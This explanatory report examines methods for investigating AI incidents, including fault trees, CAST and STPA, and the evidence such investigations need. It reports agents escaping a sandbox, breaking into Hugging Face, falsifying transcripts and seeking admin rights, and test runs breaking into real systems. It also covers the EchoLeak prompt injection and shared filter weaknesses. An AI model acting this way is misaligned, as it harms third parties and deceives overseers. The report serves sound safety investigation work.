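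Suppose a city's parking cameras use a model to recognise vehicles, and the city fines an ambulance that was on an emergency call. Two teams might apply the method as follows.

| Question | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the ambulance get a fine? | The model classified it as a delivery van. | Nobody checked the fine before it went out. |
| Why? | The training pictures included few ambulances painted like this one. | The model's confidence score was high enough for an automatic fine. |
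| Why? | The supplier had taken the pictures in another city. | The city had lowered the required score to clear a backlog. |
| Why? | The contract did not ask for local pictures. | Only two people were left to review fines. |
| Why? | Nobody who understood machine learning had read the contract. | The city had cut staff to pay for the cameras. |

The first team would conclude that the root cause was how the city buys technology, and the second that it was how the city paid for the cameras. Every answer in the table could be true. The teams reached different root causes because they answered the first question differently, and the method has no step for going back to try the other answer.

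Card (2016) writes in *The problem with ‘5 whys’* that the popularity of five whys in healthcare does not come from any evidence that it works. ECRI's *Should We Be Asking “Why Aren’t We Questioning This Method?”* (2017) summarises his objections, including that the number of whys is arbitrary and that people deduce the answers on the spot instead of observing what happened.

The objection about deduction is especially serious for a learned component. The second team can check its answers against settings, budgets and staff lists. The first team can count the ambulances in the training pictures, but the count won't show that their scarcity caused the error. The camera angle or a van parked alongside might have misled the model instead. To find out, somebody would have to run the counterfactual test on the model, changing only the paint or only the angle. Five whys doesn't require that test,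 so a team can write down its guess and move on to the next question.

### Barrier analysis and safeguards that fail together

In a barrier analysis, the investigator names the hazard and the people or things it could harm, then lists every safeguard that should have kept them apart. The investigator then asks whether each safeguard was there, whether it worked and, if not, why. At Pai's airport, for example, the pilot's lookout is the main barrier, and the sign detector is an extra one in case the pilot is distracted.

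Barrier analysis suits the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The sandbox had flaws, OpenAI had removed other barriers on purpose, and staff had not acted on warnings. These problems need quite different remedies, and an investigator can identify all three without knowing why the agents tried to get out.

However, a list of barriers can make a system look safer than it is, because one cause may disable several of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when a power cut stops both a pump and its backup. AI safeguards are prone to these failures when developers build them from the same model or train them on similar data, because the safeguards may then make the same mistakes.

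Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company screens requests to its chatbot with three filters, and that each filter misses 1 harmful request in 100. If the misses were independent, 1 harmful request in a million would get past all three. But if the company built the filters from the same language model, they may share a weakness, such as a language that the model handles badly. If that weakness accounts for a tenth of each filter's misses, at least 1 harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. A fourth filter built from the same model would probably not help, and an attacker who discovered the weakness could use it every time.

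An investigator can check for a shared weakness by collecting the requests that the first filter missed and counting how many the second one catches. The second filter's average performance doesn't show whether the two share a weakness. In a fault tree, the analyst should draw the shared weakness as a separate basic event. It then forms a minimal cut set by itself, like the power cut in Utrecht.

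### Can language models suggest the causes?

Most people who study AI incidents have no access to the filters or the training data. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, point out that outsiders seldom know the exact causes and have to infer likely ones from public reports. Mylius (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, proposed using language models to infer potential causes from incident reports, and tried this in a project for a four-week course assignment. Sidhu and colleagues describe his approach as fault-tree analysis. He hoped that combining the results from many incidents would help people decide which risks to reduce first, but cautioned that users must allow for the method's shortcomings.

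The main difficulty is that news reports often don't give the cause of a failure. A language model can still produce a plausible one, based on what usually goes wrong in such systems. A statistic built from thousands of these guesses would appear to show what causes AI failures, but it would mostly reflect what people already believe about them.

Later tests have given language models an easier task, classifying incidents. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to sort reports by type of risk and severity of harm. Spot checks suggested that in about 20 per cent of incidents its severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. Its questions about causes asked only whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional,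 and whether it came before or after deployment. On these questions, all eight models agreed with the experts' final answers more often than the experts had at first agreed with each other, but a model can answer them correctly without identifying why the system failed. A better test of Mylius's original proposal would give a language model only the early news reports of a crash and compare its suggested causes with those a safety board later established.

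Language models can also help draw fault trees, though they may leave out branches. In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), Microsoft Copilot drew a fault tree for a system that needs two of its three components to work. Such a system fails when any two components fail, so the tree should include three pairs, but Copilot included only two. Current models are much stronger, but a missing branch is still harder to spot than a wrong one. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) proposes a safer arrangement, in which a human analyst leads and the language model suggests causes to add to an existing tree. The analyst can quickly reject a bad suggestion.

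### Where the methods still work well

All three methods remain useful for the parts of an AI system that people designed directly, such as hardware, data pipelines and permissions. An engineer can check whether a sensor was connected, a file arrived in the wrong format or an account had access to a server. Finding the fault may still be difficult. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes an AI tool tested on investigations involving the company's web code. Using what was known when each investigation opened, the tool identified the root cause in 42 per cent of tests.

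Minimal cut sets are useful even when nobody can explain the learned component, because preventing any one event in a set stops the accident from happening that way. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer records. The loss required the agent to issue the command, its account to have permission to delete, and the company to have no backup. The company can withdraw the permission the same day, even if it never learns why the agent issued the command.

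This remedy is less dependable when the agent is looking for a way around it. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a new flaw soon after the company had blocked the earlier ones. The longer an agent tries to get out, the more likely it is to find a usable flaw. An analyst who puts "an agent tries to get out" and "the software has a flaw it can use" under an AND gate therefore can't multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Engineers who draw fault trees for machinery have rarely had to allow for this, because a failing part doesn't search for weaknesses in other parts.

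## Why do many accident researchers look past the root cause to the whole system?

A fault tree traces an accident back to the events that combined to cause it, many of them failures of individual parts. Many accident researchers think this leaves out too much, because accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers intended. They prefer to study how machines, staff, companies and regulators interacted, and why the system as a whole allowed the accident. They developed their methods for fields such as aviation and have only recently tried them on AI.

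### From falling dominoes to systems of control

Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes. In *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931, he argued that a person's background produces a personal fault, which leads to an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, and then to the accident and the injury. Removing one domino, preferably the unsafe act, would stop the rest from falling. Heinrich attributed 88 per cent of industrial accidents to unsafe acts.

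The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that accidents in some industries could be stopped this way. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that the parts of such a plant can interact in ways nobody foresees, and that one event can follow another too fast for anyone to step in. In a system with both properties, he expected serious accidents sooner or later, however careful the operators were. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) describes accidents under this theory as "unwanted but inevitable".

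The psychologist James Reason drew attention to decisions made long before an accident. A designer or manager can create a weakness, which he later called a latent condition, that does no harm for years until someone's mistake exposes it. Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. In 1997 the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such holes tend to grow. Managers try to save money and workers try to save effort, so an organisation drifts towards the boundary of safe operation through steps that each seem reasonable. Uber removed the second crew member from its test cars five months before the Tempe crash, a decision that fits Rasmussen's description.

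Later writers focused on how investigators treat people. Dekker (2017) criticises what he calls the "bad apple theory", the belief that complex systems would be fine if it weren't for a few unreliable people. Erik Hollnagel points out that workers constantly adjust their work to cope with imperfect conditions. These adjustments usually keep a system safe but occasionally combine to cause an accident, so he recommends studying normal work as well as failures.

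Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a general model of accidents called STAMP. In this model, people, organisations and software form a safety control structure, a hierarchy in which commands pass down and feedback passes up. An accident happens when this structure fails to keep the system within safe limits. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that new technology is changing how accidents happen, so engineers need new ways to explain them.

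Researchers disagree about where the systems approach begins. *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice* traces it back to Heinrich. *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, Joel Parker Henderson's summary of one of Leveson's handbooks, counts both Heinrich's domino model and the Swiss cheese model as versions of the older idea that accidents are chains of events.

### What is wrong with a single root cause

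In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. He argues that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a catastrophe requires several small failures at once, each necessary but none sufficient on its own.

This argument doesn't fully support Cook's conclusion. If each failure was necessary, then removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, and an investigator could reasonably choose the one that is easiest to remove. Cook's better argument is that the small failures in a system keep changing, so the same combination is unlikely to return and blocking it does little to prevent the next accident. But that argument assumes a well-defended system. A new AI product may have so few safeguards that a single flaw is enough to cause an accident, as the power cut was at the Utrecht canal lock.

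Another objection is that investigators choose where to stop. Rasmussen observed that they tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause they know how to fix. In Tempe, an investigator who stopped at the operator's phone would recommend stricter discipline, while one who went a step further would ask why she was alone in the car. Teams that use five whys have the same problem. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, describes the attraction of a root cause as an "illusion of control". A company under this illusion may keep fixing symptoms without changing the process that produces them.

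Hindsight also distorts judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them that one of the outcomes had occurred, and told the rest nothing about how the war ended. People who had not heard an outcome gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while those who had heard that the British won put it at well over half. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their answers.

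An investigator reading an agent's transcript has the same difficulty. To someone who knows the run ended in a break-in, an odd remark halfway through may look like an obvious warning. OpenAI staff let warnings pass before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but it is hard to judge how negligent this was from those warnings alone. A fairer test would collect all similar warnings from the same months, including those that came to nothing, and show them to reviewers who don't know which ones mattered.

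Leveson is most interested in the objection that an accident can happen without anything breaking. In 2006 a Comair passenger jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, which was too short, and 49 people died. The MIT slides present an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, who found no failure in the aircraft. The crew thought they were on the right runway. Their chart did not match the taxi route, which had changed during construction work. The airport had faxed a local notice to Comair, but the airline left it out of the crew's papers.

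The crew had also broken a rule by talking for 40 seconds about things other than the flight, so the accident did involve human error. But no repair to the aircraft would have prevented it, and a new crew would have had the same chart.

### The case for naming fewer causes

Systemic accounts can also obscure responsibility. If an accident has twenty contributing factors spread over six organisations, each organisation can blame the other five. Leveson's followers reply that assigning blame is a job for the courts. That division of labour is reasonable, but readers may still conclude that nobody was responsible. Investigators can reduce this risk by stating who had the authority to change each factor. They can explain why a decision seemed sensible to a manager while making clear that the manager made it.

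Long lists of factors also produce long lists of recommendations, and a company that receives forty may carry out only the ten cheapest. Henderson accepts that looking for a single cause tends to make a response easier to devise. Cook, writing about quick fixes for human error, warns that the measures people take after accidents usually make systems more complicated and so create new ways to fail. The same warning applies to a list of forty recommendations.

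None of this makes the single root cause more accurate, but it does mean that a systemic investigation needs to say which changes matter most. One way to rank them is by how many different accidents each would prevent. By that standard, regularly checking whether test drivers watch the road is a better remedy than dismissing one driver.

### How to carry out a CAST analysis

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. Henderson's summary divides it into five steps.

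1. Collect the facts. The analysts define the system, the loss and the hazard, meaning the dangerous state that led to the loss. They describe the events without drawing conclusions or assigning blame, and write down the safety rule that the system should have enforced.
2. Draw the safety control structure that was supposed to prevent this hazard, with its commands and feedback.
3. Examine each controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program. The analysts ask what it did, what it took to be true, and why its action seemed right at the time.
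4. Look for flaws that run across the whole structure, such as poor communication, pressure to save money or changes that nobody reviewed.
5. Recommend improvements, make someone responsible for each, and arrange feedback that will show whether it worked.

The third step depends on what Leveson calls the process model, which is whatever a controller takes to be true about the thing it controls. A thermostat has a very simple one, the temperature at its sensor. If the sensor is next to a radiator, a perfectly working thermostat will leave the rest of the house cold. To prevent this, the owner has to correct the process model by moving the sensor.

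Asking the same question about people often leads to the next level up in the structure. In Lexington, the air traffic controller cleared the jet for takeoff because he believed, without checking, that it was at the right runway. He was doing two people's jobs on too little sleep. Senior managers had given verbal guidance that two controllers should share the work, but the local facility took this as a preference. The managers believed the guidance was clear and did not confirm that anyone followed it.

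Analysts start with the physical events and add a controller when they need it to explain what happened at a lower level. This gives them a better reason to continue than asking "why" an arbitrary number of times, but they still have to decide when they have explained enough.

### CAST applied to the Tempe crash

The table applies the third step to the Tempe crash, starting with the car's software and ending with the state.

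| Controller | What it did | What it took to be true | What feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving software | Detected the emergency too late, then held back hard braking for a second | The object ahead would stay still or travel along the next lane | The object's earlier positions, which it discarded at each new classification |
| Operator | Watched her phone and looked up about a second before impact | The car would cope, as it had on 73 earlier trips | An alarm before the last 0.2 seconds |
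| Uber's engineers | Programmed the delay and switched off Volvo's emergency braking | False alarms were a danger, and the operator would step in when necessary | Regular evidence of whether operators were watching |
| Uber's managers | Cut the crew to one and seldom checked videos without a complaint | One trained person could watch the road and record events | Warnings from a safety department, which did not exist |
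| Arizona's transport department | Allowed testing without adequate supervision | Companies would manage the risks themselves | Safety plans, which it did not require |

The NTSB documented the actions, but several of the human beliefs in the third column are inferences that investigators would have to confirm through interviews or emails. The software's entry is more certain because the car recorded its predictions at each moment.

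The fourth step shows, across the rows, that the engineers relied on the operator, the operator on the software, the managers on both, and the state on Uber. None of them could reliably check whether the others were doing their part. Uber's later camera, which alerts a supervisor when a driver looks away, corrects this at two levels. A broader recommendation would be to review every safeguard that depends on the operator whenever the company changes the crew or the software.

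The board's report already contained nearly all of this. The main difference is that a CAST report does not open with a statement of probable cause singling out the operator.

### How STPA differs

STPA uses the same model to find hazards before an accident. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws the control structure, and then considers four ways each command could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For each unsafe case, the analyst works out what could lead the controller to behave that way.

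An old STPA analysis can help an investigator. If it includes the accident that occurred, somebody foresaw the danger and the safeguard was missing or didn't work. Otherwise, the analysts missed something or the system has changed since. An analysis can go out of date quickly at an AI company that replaces its models every few months.

### What happened when researchers tried these methods on AI

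For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They asked about STPA and about failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that scores the ways each part can fail. The interviewees liked the structure of both methods, and many liked that STPA starts from the people a system could harm. But they found it hard to decide where a system ends, and wondered how to analyse a language model with countless uses. Some said it would be difficult to draw a control structure for a model. The interviewees also expected resistance from product teams, whose performance depends on launching products.

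These were first impressions from interviewees who had no training in safety engineering and heard about five minutes of explanation before discussing each method for ten. They didn't have time to properly discuss STPA's last step. The study is good evidence that companies would find the methods hard to adopt, but it can't show whether the methods find hazards.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. The paper derives a list of unsafe commands and concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Researchers could measure that advantage by giving the same scenario to several teams, only some of which use STPA.

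Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues published a more detailed attempt, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, in June 2026. They used documents from real companies to construct an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software, then analysed how people might lose the ability to check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time.

Carlucci and colleagues used three methods in parallel. One was STECA, a related method for analysing early plans, which they applied to the published safety rules. They found about 50 places where the rules seemed incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the rules named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody who could cut it back. They caution that companies may have given people these duties without saying so publicly.

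With STPA, they found that the safety team might shut down an agent only after it had done damage, even if nobody was careless, because an approval procedure might be slow or a warning might wait in a queue. A month later, on 8 July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet, and the company's staff did not begin investigating until 19 July. The analysts had identified a danger that mattered in this case without having inside access. This does not prove that STPA predicts accidents, because a late response is a danger in almost any system.

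The third method was Hollnagel's FRAM, which traces how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. Using it, Carlucci and colleagues identified a pattern much like Rasmussen's drift. A company grants exceptions to the agent's permissions, removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and gives reviewers no extra time as the agent writes more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. In another pattern, a new model goes live overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues also worried that reviewers who read the agent's explanation with its code would check whether the two match instead of judging the code for themselves.

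Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of this happens in practice. Doing so would take internal company data. They accept that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, and those suggestions may have influenced what they considered.

A more basic problem with using FRAM for agents is that it assumes machines behave consistently, an assumption that Carlucci and colleagues had to override. It also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evades monitoring would violate that assumption, so FRAM is a poor guide to the most worrying cases.

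All three studies cover accidents that could happen. CAST has much less of a record with AI, though people have used it on very varied problems. For example, MIT PSAS, a research group on Leveson's methods, lists a 2025 thesis by Braden Brower that uses CAST to study suicide and substance abuse among sailors during a long overhaul of an American aircraft carrier. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed ways to analyse a single AI incident and described fault trees and a framework for agents, but not CAST.

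### What is the process model of a neural network?

Uber's software kept a readable process model, a list of objects with a label and a predicted path for each. Investigators could therefore see that the software had predicted Herzberg would travel alongside the car. The neural network that helped produce the labels is harder to interpret, because its weights and internal calculations do not come with a description of what they represent about the world.

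Language-model agents write down their reasoning, which seems to make their process models easier to study. In July, OpenAI's agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test, and an investigator can use such statements as evidence of what an agent took to be true. But the written reasoning may leave out what determined the action, so investigators need to check it against experiments on the language model.

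It is also harder to ask why an action made sense when a learned component took it. A pilot's action can be explained by goals, training and the information available. A learned component's action depends partly on the data and rewards that developers chose, so analysts should treat the developers as controllers too. The developers' process model is what they expect the network to do, and investigators can reconstruct it from test results, emails and design documents even when they can't interpret the network. CAST can therefore explain why a company trusted the network without explaining why the network misbehaved.

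### Does CAST find more than other methods?

The few comparisons between these methods do not show that CAST is clearly better. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) analysed the deaths of six students and their teacher in a New Zealand gorge with three methods, based on the models of Rasmussen, Reason and Leveson. They got different kinds of results from each method, with causes at different levels of the system. Underwood and Waterson (2014) compared STAMP with two other methods on a fatal train derailment at Grayrigg in England. They found that all three could support a systems approach and concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still useful. STAMP reflected systems theory more clearly, but the findings from the other two methods were more concise.

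Both comparisons used accidents that official investigators had already examined, so no method could uncover evidence those investigators had failed to collect. The same researchers also applied every method, so they could have carried ideas from one analysis to the next. Counting the causes each method finds would not show which method is better, because a method can always produce more by including trivial ones. A more informative test would give separate teams the same raw evidence from an AI incident, then have engineers who don't know which method each team used judge which recommendations would prevent the most harm.

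## What evidence does an investigation need, and who holds it?

CAST, fault trees and five whys all start from a record of what happened. In Tempe, the car had stored what its software detected and planned, so the NTSB could reconstruct the crash to a tenth of a second. Investigators of AI agents often have less evidence. Several companies may each hold part of it, some of it expires within weeks, and an agent with enough access can change the record of its own actions.

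### Which records need to survive

Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to restock its shelves, and one night the agent orders ten times too much insulin. An investigator would want eight kinds of record:

- The exact model version. Developers sometimes keep a product's name when they replace the model behind it, so the name alone may not identify the weights.
- The system prompt in force that night.
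- The sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word.
- The inputs, including the full text of every document the agent retrieved. A link is not enough, because the supplier may have changed the page by morning.
- The tool calls and their results. These show whether the agent asked for 400 boxes or the ordering software misread 40.
- Snapshots of the files the agent used, from before and after the run.
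- Timestamps that agree between the pharmacy's computers and the supplier's.
- Human decisions, such as who set the spending limit, who approved the order and what the screen showed them at the time.

The pharmacy could easily destroy some of this evidence while fixing the problem. If someone corrects the prompt and updates the model the next morning without saving the old versions, nobody can repeat the run.

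### Which records reveal which causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, link each kind of record to the causes it can reveal, which they sort into three classes. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code connecting the model to its users and tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, and include the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed its inputs, understood them, chose what to do or carried it out. Ezell and colleagues use this term for observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

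| Class of cause | Example at the pharmacy | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training rewarded the agent for never running out of stock | System prompt, scaffolding logs, training documents, log of changes |
| Contextual factor | The supplier's page did not state how many pens were in a box | User's request, retrieved pages, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive error | The agent retrieved the right quantity but used another | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

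One incident can involve all three classes of failure, since a bad prompt or a confusing page can lead the agent into an error. The agent's written reasoning, its actions and the timestamps help in investigating every class.

Investigators need logs of changes because several changes can combine to cause a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Investigators would need a list of those changes to test them separately and in combination.

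Ezell and colleagues also apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories describe the attack but not why the model followed the instructions. It may have misclassified the hidden text as a request from the user, or it may have classified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. These errors could need different fixes, and an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning to tell them apart.

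The framework produces hypotheses, which investigators still have to test, often by running the model again. Its table of records marks users' prompts and retrieved information as useful for finding contextual factors but not cognitive errors. This is too narrow, because investigators can't tell that an agent misunderstood a request without reading the request.

### Black boxes for cars, robots and agents

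Many cars carry an event data recorder, a device that saves a few measurements from just before a crash. Under the American standard, it traditionally stored speed, braking and accelerator use twice a second for five seconds. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends this to ten times a second for twenty seconds. The recorder helps show what the driver did but provides little information about automation. In Tempe, the radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a five-second recording would have missed that detection, and it would not have included the software's changing classifications.

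In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the relevant parts of the system's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who was responsible.

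It is hard to tell which parts of a neural network's internal state are relevant, because its calculations have no readable labels. A practical substitute is to keep the weights and the exact inputs so that someone can repeat the calculations later.

An agent's transcript may also be less reliable than a flight recorder's data, because an agent with command-line access may be able to alter the files or programs that record its actions.

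### Gaps and forgeries in the Hugging Face evidence

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left an unusually large amount of evidence. Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and two METR researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. OpenAI supplied all of this material, because the investigators could request data but not search the company's systems.

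Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments reset during the runs. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could copy this check, which uses one record to estimate the gaps in another. However, it cannot detect activity missing from both, and it did not cover the other channels through which the agents communicated.

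The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to recover these. The investigators therefore estimated them, and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. Such estimates can show that activity peaked on 11 July, but they are less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first.

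The most troubling finding was that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent, so that the record of a command or its result did not match what had happened. All the forgeries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' written reasoning suggested that the forgeries were meant to fool the software scoring their work, not human investigators. The count is a minimum because the automated search missed some forgeries that the investigators already knew about, and more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

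The message board may not be fully reliable either. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they thought it unlikely that the copy had changed much.

Transcripts are still useful, but these findings mean that investigators should compare them with a record the agent could not write to. Hugging Face's server logs provided such a record for part of the attack. To check actions that stayed inside its own systems, OpenAI would need to keep a second log on a machine that agents cannot reach.

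### How the crash data in Benavides v. Tesla came to light

Evidence can also be hard to get when the company that made a product controls the data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

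Thadani and Siddiqui reported in the Washington Post (*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*) that the car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a file showing what its cameras had detected. The car then marked its own copy for deletion. Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle site that was highly critical of Tesla's conduct, reports that this happened within about three minutes of the crash.

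About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him files and told him they were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. This mattered because switching on the computer can start software updates, which might have destroyed the snapshot.

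For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and asked a hacker known as greentheonly for help. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but he objected and worked from a forensic copy, which leaves the original untouched. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

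Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along. But an engineer on its Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy, and Thadani and Siddiqui do not reconcile the two accounts. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

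The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 miles per hour. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that the car had also correctly detected that it was leaving the drivable surface, but neither alerted the driver nor activated emergency braking. With the snapshot, the plaintiffs could argue that the software had detected the danger and still gave no warning. Jurors might otherwise have supposed that the cameras had missed the danger, which is a different defect and needs a different repair.

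Tesla argued that the same data proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible, and the company had to pay $243 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting it. The jurors may have reacted to the argument over the missing data as well as to the data itself, so the verdict does not reliably show what the snapshot proved.

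Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, advised in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that after a serious Tesla crash, nobody should touch the computer and someone should document everyone who handles it. Those precautions may no longer be enough to recover the data. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla had since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the same data after a crash today.

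### What European law requires companies to keep

For high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU's AI Act addresses both the loss of logs and changes to the system after an incident. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act doesn't require it to wait for their permission.

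Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The ban on altering evidence is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

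Six months would have been far too short in Key Largo, where the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot after five and a half years. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, asked developers to describe the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that kept few records could meet that requirement with a very short description.

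### How long should companies keep private conversations?

Keeping chat logs for longer poses a serious privacy risk, because people discuss their health, marriages and debts with chatbots. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to search the logs for answers that copied their articles. OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy.

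The duty to save new logs ended that September, though OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The preservation order had affected a very large number of people outside the lawsuit, and a sample was enough to study how often ChatGPT copied articles.

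A sample is much less useful for investigating rare events. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched 141,006 stored test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet without permission. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. A random 1 per cent sample would have had a 94 per cent chance of missing all six.

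As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a limited period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and keep logs for longer from the start when agents do risky work, such as making financial decisions. The public incident report could contain a redacted version of the logs. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no retention, which may make a full investigation impossible.

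This compromise works only if someone notices the incident before the logs expire. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, so a 30-day limit would have erased its logs before the search began. But those incidents occurred in test runs, which contained no customers' secrets. Companies could keep test transcripts for years with little risk to anyone's privacy, and reserve short limits for customers' conversations.

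### How the evidence is split between companies

Several companies usually contribute to one AI product, and each holds different evidence.

| Company | Evidence it is likely to hold |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, training records, full written reasoning |
| Cloud host | Copies of the machines, network traffic, access logs |
| Tool maker | Requests the agent sent and replies it received |
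| Evaluator | Test instructions, network settings, logs of the runs |
| Deployer | System prompt, users' requests, human approvals |

The EU AI Act also divides the duties. A deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system must inform the provider and then the authorities. The provider must have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act, although this requirement doesn't apply to most free and open-source tools. An investigator may therefore have to read the contracts to find out who was supposed to keep a particular log.

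Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 80 per cent of deployments depend on three model providers. If one provider's model has a defect, investigators of accidents at many businesses may need evidence from that provider. Trout and colleagues, who include several insurers, suggest that insurance companies encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would give businesses a financial reason to secure their suppliers' records in advance.

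### Four developers and one contractor

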